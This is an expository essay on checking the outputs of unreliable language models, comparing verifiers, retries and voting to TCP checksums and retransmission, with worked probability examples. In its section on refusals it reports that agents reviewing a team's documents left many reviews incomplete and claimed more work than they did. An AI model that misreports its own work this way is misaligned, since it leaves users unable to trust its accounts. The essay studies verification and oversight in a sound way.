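In one respect this is a better check than TCP's, whose error rate depends on the damage being random. Freivalds's bound holds for every wrong C, even one that an attacker has designed to pass, provided that whoever produced C could not predict the coin tosses. The harness's designer therefore doesn't have to characterise how the model tends to fail, one of the hardest steps in Snover's recipe for building on unreliable components.

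But many questions have no such check, and a small change to a question can remove the check. If a model proposes a delivery route shorter than 500 kilometres, the harness can add up the distances and confirm that the route visits every address. If the model adds that no shorter route exists, nobody knows a quick way to check that in general. The check must also cover everything the user wants. A harness that only tests whether a list of names is in alphabetical order will accept a sorted list even if the model has dropped half the names.

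### Formal proofs

Mathematicians can make almost any proof easy to check by writing it in a formal language, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program called a proof checker, such as the widely used Lean, then tests each step. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof or how many failed attempts came first, so the check works even when the author is unreliable.

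On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both came with versions for Lean.

The theorem concerns two quantities computed from a square matrix, the determinant and the permanent. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger matrices, each way of choosing one entry from every row and column gives a product. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. The number of products grows very quickly with the size of the matrix, but a well-known shortcut gives the determinant without listing them. The theorem rules out a comparable shortcut for the permanent. Over ordinary numbers, the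 number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size.

When Lean accepts a proof like this, it certifies that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms. It does not check that the statement matches what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP. That depends on how the formal statement defines a computation, which numbers it allows and what counts as growing too fast. If the definition of a computation accidentally ruled out multiplying by a constant such as one half, the theorem would cover only a weaker kind of computation, and Lean would still accept a correct proof of it.

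Smaller misunderstandings are easy to make. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and its standard mathematical library sets any number divided by zero to 0. These conventions are convenient, but a reader who doesn't know them may misread a statement that looks familiar. Contradictory conditions can also make a statement trivially true. Lean will accept a proof that every natural number below zero is prime, because there are no such numbers.

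Somebody therefore has to read the statement and its definitions. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it takes a person who understands the original question. Saltzer, Reed and Clark argued that the network cannot fully implement some functions without the application's knowledge. A proof checker has the same limitation, because it can verify the proof but not whether the statement matches what somebody meant.

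### Programs and tests

Few programmers write a complete formal specification of what their software should do. Most write tests instead, each of which runs the program on a chosen input and checks for an expected result. Tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so a wrong program can pass them all. Tests can also reject a correct program. In TCP, rejecting good data does little harm. If the receiver discards a packet because only its checksum was damaged, the sender transmits the same data again and the transfer takes slightly longer.

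In a system built around a model, rejecting good work can stop the job. *Agent Mesh* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents handed programming work to one another and automatic gates decided what to accept. Unexpectedly, the gates themselves were a main source of outages, and the paper records twelve distinct cases. An agent would do what the gate required, be rejected again, and keep submitting byte-for-byte identical evidence until it had used up its whole budget.

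One gate rejected a standard coding pattern sixteen times across four services, although the framework's documentation recommended it. The most wasteful failure took 107 agent turns and produced no accepted changes. The system had chosen the wrong files to repair and let the agent read and write only those, so the agent could not open the faulty file.

*Agent Mesh* traces several of these failures to gates whose built-in assumptions did not hold in every setting. As in the Lean examples, the written rule did not fully capture what its author wanted. This problem hardly arises for a file transfer, because the rule, that the bytes must match, is also the goal.

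### Prose, plans and advice

A summary, a business plan or medical advice usually has no formal criterion for success and often no single right answer. Two good summaries of the same report may not share a single sentence. A person or another model has to verify the work, and judging it takes much of the knowledge needed to do it. A person who wants to be sure that a summary of a long contract omits nothing important has to read the contract, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Advice can be even harder to check, because its results may take years to appear and may depend on many other factors.

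A model is a cheaper judge than a person, but it can make results worse. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested agents that hand over certain decisions, such as whether their work is correct, to a separate system called Jev. On a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks, checking by Jev raised the success rate of a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, from 60% to 66%. It lowered the rate of the much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol from 88% to 81%, along with the rates of all the other models tested.

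Two recorded tasks show how both results came about. In one, the small model left a formula in a cell that should have held a value. Jev rejected the work, and the model eventually wrote the value. In the other, Sol correctly left some cells blank. Jev rejected that too, and Sol filled them with the word "Keep", which made a correct spreadsheet wrong.

A judge's mistaken rejections can do more harm when the model is strong, because more of its answers are right to begin with. Suppose a judge rejects 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Out of 100 answers from a model that is right 60% of the time, it rejects 32 wrong answers and 6 right ones. Out of 100 from a model that is right 88% of the time, it rejects about 10 wrong answers and 9 right ones, so nearly half of its rejections are mistaken. In TCP, a mistaken rejection would lead to a second copy of the same data, whereas a model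 told that its right answer is wrong may change it.

### Turning an edit into a copy

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures editing by the same standard as a file transfer, by comparing the final document with the original. A model makes an edit and then, in a new session, reverses it. A perfect editor would restore the original document, so the comparison doesn't require a correct version of the edit in between.

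Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields of work, from accounting and crystallography to music notation, and uses real documents, such as the accounting ledger of a non-profit organisation. The first instruction is to split the ledger into separate files by type of expense, and the second is to merge them again in date order. When an edit would normally destroy information, such as the original order of the sections in a report, the model must save that information in a separate file for later use. Each test runs ten of these round trips in a row, for 20 interactions in total.

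The final comparison is looser than a checksum, because an edit can harmlessly change 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms. For each field, the researchers wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts and scores how well two versions match. Ingredients and steps each count for 40% of a recipe's score, and tips count for 20%. Rearranging the ingredients doesn't lower the score, but changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers it a lot.

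Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. Six of them scored as follows, with 100 meaning that the document survived intact:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

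The three best models lost about 25% on average by the end, and all 19 models lost an average of 50%. Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5 had similar scores after two interactions but very different scores after 20, so a short test would have been misleading. Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it without loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored at least 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields.

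Many round trips were almost perfect, but a few lost 10 points or more, and these large failures accounted for about 80% of the total loss. GPT 5.4 had at least one such failure in 55% of its runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 38%. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest mostly altered it. Counting the entries before and after may reveal a deletion, but not an altered entry. The better models made fewer errors overall, but a larger share of their errors were silent.

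Comparing the result of a round trip with the original can't show whether the model did what it was asked. A model that makes only part of an edit has less to reverse, and may score well for doing less work. To check whether instructions had been followed, Laban and colleagues relied on a model as judge, using GPT 5.4 to classify 12,409 editing steps. It classified the instruction as fully or partly carried out in 94% of them, but only partly in about 17%, so the round-trip scores may be slightly too high.

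The method also works only for exactly reversible edits, which excludes requests such as making a recipe more appealing. In a real product, it would require a second edit each time, and it could reject a good edit because the model made a mistake while reversing it.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* cautions against reading too much into the results, because the benchmark is a stress test with little human supervision and does not measure whether users got what they needed. Laban and colleagues gave four models a simple harness with tools for editing files and running code, and it lowered their scores by about six points on average. Microsoft points out that commercial products have much more sophisticated harnesses, which can reduce the damage with verification loops and field-specific tools. That is a reasonable objection to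 treating 25% as a forecast. But a verification loop needs something to check the output against, and for this benchmark the researchers had to write a separate comparison program for every field.

Newer models would probably do better. OpenAI's score rose from 14.7 with GPT 4o to 71.5 with GPT 5.4, which came 16 months later, in March 2026. The 19 models include none of the leading ones from late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

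A general-purpose judge would have saved the researchers most of this programming, so they tested one. They asked GPT 5.4 to rate from 0 to 100 how closely the reconstructed document matched the original in meaning. They then compared its ratings with their own programs' scores using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the documents in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Over 9,851 pairs, the correlation was 0.63.

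Many of those pairs were easy because one document was much shorter than the other. Among pairs of similar length, the correlation fell to 0.47, so the judge's ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the scores. Simple measures of overlapping text reached about 0.40 on the same pairs. The judge tended to rate damaged documents too highly because they still looked much like the originals. It had the original for comparison, which a judge of a new plan or a piece of advice would not have.

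The success with Python is unlikely to be a coincidence. Laban and colleagues connect their results to earlier findings that language models do best in fields where a program can verify the answer. Developers can use such a program to train a model by automatically rewarding correct work. Models therefore tend to make the fewest mistakes in fields where an endpoint has an easy, strict check, and that check is often missing where mistakes are more common.

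### Refusing to answer

When an answer is hard to check, it helps if the model declines to answer questions it would get wrong. The harness can respond to a refusal, which is an erasure, by searching for the information or asking a person, but a confident wrong guess is a silent error.

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, distinguish failed calls to a language model from bad output. They consider machinery such as robots and power grids, where the model might choose settings for a faster automatic controller. If a call fails, the controller keeps its previous settings, as it would after losing a packet, but if the model invents a bad setting, the controller accepts it. Du and Chan class the bad setting as a corrupted measurement and "not an erasure", and they analyse it as a disturbance of limited size. If the controller's response changes by at most L for each unit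 of change in the setting, an error in the setting changes the response by at most L times the size of the error.

This requires a limit on how large the model's errors usually are. Du and Chan present the approach as a design template and leave each application to justify the limit. The size of an error must also be measurable, as it is when a temperature setting is wrong by two degrees. There is no comparable measure for confusing the two parties to a contract.

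Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, released the AA-Omniscience test to measure how often models guess. Most tests count only correct answers, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer gains nothing. AA-Omniscience instead adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for refusals. The same guess then loses 0.8 points on average, and guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely than not to be right. When the test appeared in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero.

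Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, rather than declining, among all those it fails to answer correctly. In November 2026, it reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

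Suppose an endpoint can use either of two models, each of which answers 50 out of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 50, the first model answers 59% wrongly and declines the rest, so about 30 of its 80 answers are wrong, more than a third. The second answers only 4% of them wrongly, so 2 of its 52 answers are wrong. An endpoint with no way to check the answers can rely far more on the second model.

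A low rate of guessing does not by itself make a model useful, because a model that knows very little can achieve one by declining to answer nearly everything it doesn't know. In Artificial Analysis's results, a very small model, with about a billion parameters, has a rate of 1%. The firm ranks Gemini 4 Carbon above Argon on the combined score, despite Carbon's higher rate of guessing, because Carbon answers more questions correctly.

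Refusals are also harder to repair than lost packets, because no sender holds a copy of the missing answer. The harness can detect which answer is missing but may have nothing to replace it with.

Agents working on long tasks can also hide gaps. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examined agents that had to review large collections of documents. In one scenario, an agent had to turn a software team's 519 documents into a planning brief. The important findings in those documents included a backup job that reported success when it had failed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable left 128 reviews incomplete, and in 87 of them the agent explicitly claimed to have done more than it had.

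If the agent had said which documents it hadn't read, the user could have asked for the rest. The harness can often recover that information, because it runs the agent's tool calls and can record every file the agent opens. Comparing that record with the list of files takes little compute and shows exactly which files the agent didn't open, but not whether it understood what it read.

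## Retrying when the check sometimes passes wrong answers

TCP retries by sending the same data again, which *Rich-ARQ* (2026) describes as typical of systems that retransmit. The correct data exists before the first attempt, so each retry only has to deliver it intact.

After a verifier rejects an answer, the harness has the model generate a new one, because it has no original to resend as TCP does. The new answer may be right, obviously wrong, or wrong in a way that the verifier misses, so each retry adds a chance of accepting a wrong answer as well as a chance of getting a right one. TCP also risks accepting corrupted data when it retries, but its checksum misses so few errors that most applications ignore the risk. For a harness, the risk depends on how often the verifier accepts wrong answers.

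### The accuracy of accepted answers

Suppose each attempt is right with probability p. The verifier accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. A wrong answer that it accepts is a false positive. The harness keeps asking until the verifier accepts something, so each attempt ends in one of three ways:

- The answer is right and the verifier accepts it, with probability p·t.
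- The answer is wrong and the verifier accepts it, with probability (1 − p)·f.
- The verifier rejects the answer, and the harness tries again.

A rejection puts the harness back where it started, with the same probabilities as before. It delays the final answer but doesn't change how likely that answer is to be right. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore:

p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

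The number of retries does not appear in the formula. Take a model that is right 40% of the time and a verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, 40 are right and 38 of those pass, while 60 are wrong and 12 of those pass. The verifier accepts 50 answers, of which 38, or 76%, are right. Limiting the number of attempts changes how often the harness gets an answer, but not this percentage:

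| Attempts allowed | Accepts a right answer | Accepts a wrong answer | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 12% | 50% |
| 2 | 57% | 18% | 25% |
| 3 | 66.5% | 21% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 75.9% | 24.0% | 0.1% |

With ten attempts, the user gets twice as many right answers and twice as many wrong ones as with one attempt. In network terms, the retries have replaced erasures (detected losses) with a mixture of right answers and silent errors.

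Communications engineers use the same formula for retransmission. *Correct Undetected Errors with List Decoding in ARQ Error-control Systems* (2018) defines a system's error probability as the chance of an undetected error divided by the chance of an undetected error or a correct packet. Suppose 99% of packets arrive intact, every intact packet passes, and one in 65,536 damaged packets passes, as would happen with a 16-bit checksum and random damage. Then about 1.5 in every ten million accepted packets are wrong.

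The difference between 76% and this figure comes mostly from the check. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, where the verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f. The model starts with odds of 2 to 3, and multiplying by 0.95/0.2, or 4.75, raises them to about 3.2 to 1. To reach 99% accuracy with the same model, f would have to fall from 20% to about 0.6%. With a verifier as strong as the checksum, only about one accepted answer in 40,000 would be wrong, even though most of the model's attempts fail.

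Network designers can make a check much stronger by adding a few bits. According to *Coding Versus ARQ in Fading Channels* (2009), a check of k bits leaves an undetected error rate of roughly the packet error rate divided by 2 to the power k, so each extra bit halves the number of errors that get through. The paper concludes that a designer with a strict limit on undetected errors should lengthen the check and leave the transmission rate almost unchanged. Freivalds's test for matrix multiplication improves in a similar way, since each new round of coin tosses at least halves the risk of accepting a wrong answer. Adding software tests is less predictable, because the tenth test may catch only mistakes that the first nine already caught.

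### Easy and hard tasks

So far p has been the same for every task. When tasks differ in difficulty, as real tasks do, retrying can lower the accuracy of accepted answers.

Suppose a harness has 200 tasks. The model is right 90% of the time on 100 easy ones and 10% of the time on 100 hard ones. The verifier accepts every right answer and 20% of wrong ones. On the first attempt, it accepts 90 right and 2 wrong answers on the easy tasks, and 10 right and 18 wrong answers on the hard tasks. Of the 120 accepted answers, 100 are right, or 83%.

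The other 80 tasks have no accepted answer yet, and 72 of them are hard. If the harness retries until every task has an accepted answer, these 80 tasks add about 34 right answers and 46 wrong ones. Overall accuracy falls to 67%, even with the same model and verifier, because the first attempt settled most of the easy tasks and the retries went mainly to tasks on which the model usually fails.

Retrying still produced more right answers in total, 134 instead of 100, but it also produced more wrong ones. In this example, retrying is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 70% of the benefit from a right one.

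*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same accuracy formula for a verifier that accepts all right answers. The number of attempts does not formally affect accuracy in this formula. But if a problem's first accepted answer comes on the eighth attempt, the seven earlier failures are evidence that the problem is hard for the model. The paper proves that the expected chance of a false positive rises with the number of attempts needed to get an accepted answer, and a mathematical experiment found this pattern in practice.

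To test this, they had the model Qwen3-8B write up to eight responses to each problem. The verifier compared only the final answer with an answer key. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected response, and sampled 100 accepted responses from each group. Three people with mathematics PhDs, who did not know which group a response came from, then marked them again:

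| Attempts needed | False positives among accepted responses |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

With only 100 responses per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% is unlikely to be. The percentages are probably higher than they would be for all accepted responses, because the groups leave out problems on which the first two responses both passed, and those problems would tend to be the easiest.

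Even an answer key can't distinguish a solution from a lucky guess. In an example from Rao and colleagues, a model had to find the reciprocal of the decimal part of the square root of 2. One response broke down into strings of unrelated words and then gave 2.414, which is correct to three decimal places. Accepting such responses is a problem if the reader needs the reasoning or if a developer trains another model on them. Language models also did poorly as replacement graders. On separate samples from the group that needed 5–8 attempts, two models found false-positive rates of only 24% and 13%.

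### Stroebl's programming experiments

Much of the interest in resampling came from the hope that a cheap model with enough attempts could match an expensive one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open model up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming issues. The share it solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. A problem counted as solved if any attempt passed its tests, so the results could not reveal wrong answers that passed.

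Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, separated the two. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises with a few tests each, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+, extended versions with many more tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and counted a program as a false positive if it passed those but failed the extended tests. For each exercise, they collected at least 200 programs per model on HumanEval+, and 1,000 from one especially weak model, so that few exercises would lack a passing program. They collected 50 on MBPP+.

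One exercise asks for a program that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote one that also removed the decimal part of each number, turning 2.5 into 2. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed. The harness stops retrying once the tests pass, so retrying could not have exposed the mistake.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were more often wrong. This limits what retries can achieve, because as retries increase, a weak model's accuracy approaches the share of its accepted programs that are right. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than that, the weak model cannot match it. Stroebl and colleagues found that many of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited retries. The false positives also tended to be worse code in other ways, such as not following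 instructions on how to name variables.

The experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, and current models would solve most of these exercises on the first attempt. The ceiling follows from the arithmetic, so it exists whatever the model's age, but its height depends heavily on the tests. Exercises with poor tests accounted for most of the effect, so an engineer might gain more by improving those tests than by making more attempts.

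The researchers also asked how many attempts a harness should allow if false positives do harm. They took 200 programs per HumanEval exercise, shuffled them 1,000 times, and each time went through them until one passed or the harness reached its limit. A right program scored 1 point, and the harness scored 0 if no program passed. A false positive lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, depending on the penalty being tested. The scoring ignored computing time. When a false positive lost 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown. In some cases it was zero, meaning the model was not worth using.

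The reason is the mixture of easy and hard tasks. The researchers built a simple model of it with values measured from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of wrong ones. These values give the following results for each attempt, counting only tasks that still have no accepted program:

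| Attempt | Share of remaining tasks that are hard | Chance of accepting a right program | Chance of accepting a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, a second attempt is worthwhile but a third is not. If a wrong program does twice as much harm, the harness should stop after one attempt. If the harm is more than about five times the good, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average.

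The best limit is sometimes higher. For some models, including the Code Llama family, false positives increased much more gradually, which allowed many more attempts when a wrong answer did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. A team choosing a retry limit would therefore need to measure how quickly false positives increase for its own model on its own tasks, and decide how much harm a wrong answer would do.

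### A better model can need a better verifier

The value of f depends on both the verifier and the model whose answers it checks, although the formula treats f as a property of the verifier alone. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed the HumanEval programs and calculated the share of each model's wrong programs that passed the original tests. It rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and this share was 0.97.

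This is consistent with the finding that weaker models produce more false positives, because the two results use different denominators. Iyengar's figure is the share of wrong programs that pass, while the earlier one is the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model writes fewer wrong programs, but a larger share of them are nearly right and pass a short set of tests. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 88% of its passing programs are right. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 97% of its passing programs are right.

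The strong model is still the better choice, but an engineer who assumed that the verifier's error rate had stayed at 1.5% would expect only 0.17% of accepted programs to be wrong. In this example, 3.3% would be wrong, about twenty times as many. A network engineer doesn't have this problem when replacing a cable with a better one, because cleaner transmission doesn't make the remaining errors harder to detect.

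A verifier that scores answers is easier to adjust than one that only passes or fails them. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers, on a set of mathematics problems. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of them accepted wrong answers from a larger Llama model more often than wrong answers from a smaller one. When Iyengar reset the pass mark for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, the pattern disappeared. This adjustment requires some answers that people have already graded, and it can't be made to a fixed set of software tests, which has no pass mark.

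### Asking the verifier again

Iyengar proves that taking a majority vote of several verdicts on the same answer can raise or lower the ceiling on accuracy. Accepting an answer multiplies the odds that it is right by t/f, where t is the probability of accepting a right answer and f is the probability of accepting a wrong one. Extra verdicts therefore help only if they raise t/f. They can help even if f increases, as long as t increases by a larger factor.

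One of Iyengar's examples shows how extra verdicts can make accepted answers less accurate. Suppose 60% of wrong answers are persuasive and the verifier accepts them three times out of four, but it accepts the other 40% only one time in twenty. A single verdict accepts 47% of wrong answers. With a very large number of verdicts, the majority almost always accepts the persuasive answers and rejects the others, so f, the share of wrong answers accepted, rises to 60%. If the verifier always accepts the same 90% of right answers and rejects the rest, t, the share of right answers accepted, stays at 90%. For a model that is right 40% of the time, the accuracy of accepted answers falls from 56% to 50%.

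If the verifier instead accepts each right answer 60% of the time, a majority vote over many checks accepts nearly all right answers. The increase in f is the same as before, but t increases more, and accuracy rises from 46% to 53%.

Iyengar found examples of both with real judges, using answers from Llama 3.1 70B and verdicts from eight language models. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, using nine verdicts instead of one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, a proportionally larger increase for wrong answers. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, though the average barely changed. One reason is that a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges.

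Extra verdicts helped on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Nine verdicts cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of right ones by 7%. With 64 attempts per question, the share of questions for which the system submitted a right answer rose by 4.8 percentage points. An engineer could not have predicted from the verifier alone which of the two sets would benefit. Iyengar proposes a small trial on tasks with known answers to measure the error rates before the team divides its budget between attempts and verdicts.

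### Replacing a right answer with a wrong one

A verifier also rejects some right answers, and a model that has to answer again may not find the right one a second time.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) measured this on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The model was LLaMA-2-7B-chat, which is old and weak, and it solved 367 of 1,319 problems on the first attempt. A program checked the model's written working for signs of error, such as false equations or unused numbers, and flagged 540 answers. It was fairly accurate, since 473 of the flagged answers were wrong and only 67 were right.

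The harness then replaced every flagged answer with a second attempt. This corrected 58 of the 473 wrong answers but made 50 of the 67 right ones wrong. The net gain was eight problems out of 1,319, which could easily be due to chance.

Let R be the share of flagged wrong answers that a retry corrects, and D the share of flagged right answers that it makes wrong. Hegde shows that replacing the flagged answers raises accuracy only if the share of them that are wrong exceeds D / (R + D). Here R was 12.3% and D was 74.6%, so at least 85.9% of the flagged answers had to be wrong. The detector was just above that threshold, with 87.6% of its flagged answers wrong.

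For a network that delivers 99% of packets intact, R is 99% and D is 1%, even if nobody checks the second copy. Resending then reduces errors whenever more than 1% of the rejected packets are damaged. TCP can therefore discard packets that are only slightly likely to be damaged, but a harness around a weak model should replace an answer only when it is almost certainly wrong.

Better detection would have helped Hegde's system only a little. With the same 540 retries and the same repair rate, a perfect detector would have added an estimated 66 correct answers. Doubling the repair rate would have added about as many, but repairs were difficult because two-thirds of the wrong answers contained no false equation. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. The model began by multiplying 16 by 3 and arrived at $82 instead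 of $18, though its arithmetic was correct. Since there was no arithmetic error to fix, the model had to start over on a problem it had just failed.

A stronger model should repair more answers and damage fewer, and Hegde does not expect the exact figures to carry over. But the trade-off remains. GPT-6.1 Sol's spreadsheet scores fell when Jev checked its work, which shows that much newer models can also lose right answers this way.

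Hegde's harness accepted the second attempt without checking it, which made the damage worse. If the harness instead retries until a reliable verifier accepts an answer, a mistaken rejection only delays the result.

### When the verifier is almost never wrong

Resampling works best when f is zero or close to it. At zero, the formula gives an accuracy of 100% for any model that is ever right, and retrying works like retransmission. The model's quality then affects only the number of attempts, which averages 1/(p·t). A model that is right 40% of the time, with a verifier that accepts 95% of right answers, needs 2.6 attempts on average. If the verifier accepts only half of the right answers, the model needs five.

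Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers from their argument, and say that false negatives (right answers that the verifier rejects) matter less because the model can try again. Brown and colleagues found that with repeated attempts at formal proofs, checked by Lean, the small model Llama 3 8B outperformed a single attempt by GPT-4o. Their system had no such checker for school and competition mathematics in ordinary prose. The share of competition problems with at least one right attempt rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000, but their methods for picking out the right answer improved at most from 40.5% to 41.4%.

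False negatives only add time if the verifier accepts at least some right answers to every task and the harness has the resources for more attempts. Brown and colleagues found that the first condition can't be taken for granted. They ran the tests for 122 competitive programming problems on solutions known to be correct, and for 35 of the problems some of these solutions failed. Some tests accepted only one particular output where the problem allowed several. A model could still pass such a test eventually by happening to produce the expected output, but retrying won't help if a test contradicts the problem.

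The second condition matters most when attempts are expensive. Iyengar studied an agent that repaired real software, with a language model as the verifier. With only one attempt per issue, using the verifier lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct repairs and the agent couldn't submit another. Giving no answer counted the same as giving a wrong one, so the verifier might still be worth using if a wrong repair is much worse than none. For the same agent, Iyengar's planning method used no verifier when one attempt was allowed, a lenient pass mark for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

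How small f has to be also depends on the model. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of the competitive programming problems per attempt. For a problem with that chance of success, if the verifier accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, only 17% of the accepted answers would be right. If it accepts one wrong answer in 65,536, about 93% would be right. With a model that is usually right, almost all the answers accepted by either verifier would be right.

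Gemma-2B's success rate rose to 7.1% with 10,000 attempts per problem. If every problem had been equally hard, the rate would have reached about 86%. The model effectively could not solve most of the problems, and for those even a perfect verifier would only have kept rejecting wrong answers. A harness therefore needs a limit on retries, as TCP has.

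## Checking each step or only the final result

A final check shows whether to accept a result, but it does not limit how much work a failure wastes. Saltzer and colleagues considered a network that loses one packet in a hundred. Suppose a program sends a whole file over it, checks the file at the end and starts again if anything is missing. Each attempt succeeds only if every packet arrives. For a file of 100 packets, the chance is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 packets, it is about 1 in 23,000.

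The waste shrinks if the program checks and resends smaller pieces. For a 1,000-packet file on the same network, the sender has to transmit this many packets on average:

| Piece that the sender checks and resends | Packets sent |
|---|---|
| Whole file | 23 million |
| 100 packets | 2,732 |
| 10 packets | 1,106 |
| 1 packet | 1,010 |

Resending individual packets adds about 1% to the traffic, however long the file is. Packet checks cannot replace the final check, but without them a large transfer might never finish.

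Saltzer and colleagues suggest building whatever reliability takes little effort into the lower layers, then seeing how often the final check still fails. The end-to-end argument does not determine which layer should make the early checks. A network can save time by repairing a loss close to where it happened, but applications that don't need the repairs also bear the overhead. The receiving program can instead send back a checksum of the part of the file it has so far, and the sender can resend whatever arrived damaged.

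The same arithmetic applies when a language model works through a long task in which each step depends on the last. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how many steps a model can complete before the chance that it has made no errors falls to 50%. If every step is equally accurate and one error ruins the task, a model with 99% accuracy reaches 69 steps, one with 99.9% reaches 693, and one with 99.99% reaches about 6,930. A gain that looks trivial on a short test can therefore make much longer tasks possible. Still, a 50% chance of completing a million steps would require an error rate of about one in 1.5 million.

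### A million steps without an error

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 2^D − 1 moves with D discs, which is 1,023 moves for ten discs and 1,048,575 for twenty. In the Apple experiments that started the dispute over this puzzle, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six discs, and with more their success rate fell to zero. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a system called MAKER to solve it with twenty. MAKER handles each move as follows:

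1. The harness writes a prompt containing the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current positions of the discs.
2. The model replies with one move and the positions that result from it.
3. If the reply is too long or has the wrong format, the harness discards it.
4. Otherwise, the reply counts as one vote for that exact move and those exact positions. The harness keeps making new calls until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
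5. The winning positions go into the prompt for the next move.

To work out how reliable the vote is, suppose each call gives the right answer with probability p, and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Changing every right vote to a wrong one, and every wrong vote to a right one, produces a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so the chance that the right answer wins is:

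1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 2, the vote goes wrong about once in a million steps. The puzzle has slightly more than a million steps, so the chance of getting them all right is only about 35%. With k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, and the chance of a perfect run is 99.9%. For the whole twenty-disc puzzle, the formula gives:

| Required lead (k) | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
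|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 | almost 0 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | almost 0 | 98.9% | almost 100% |
| 6 | 14% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 8 | 97.6% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Voting needs few calls for the reliability it provides. At p = 0.999, a lead of three takes just over three calls per step on average. Raising the required lead by one vote cuts errors by a factor of about 1,000, so a task a thousand times longer would need a lead of only four.

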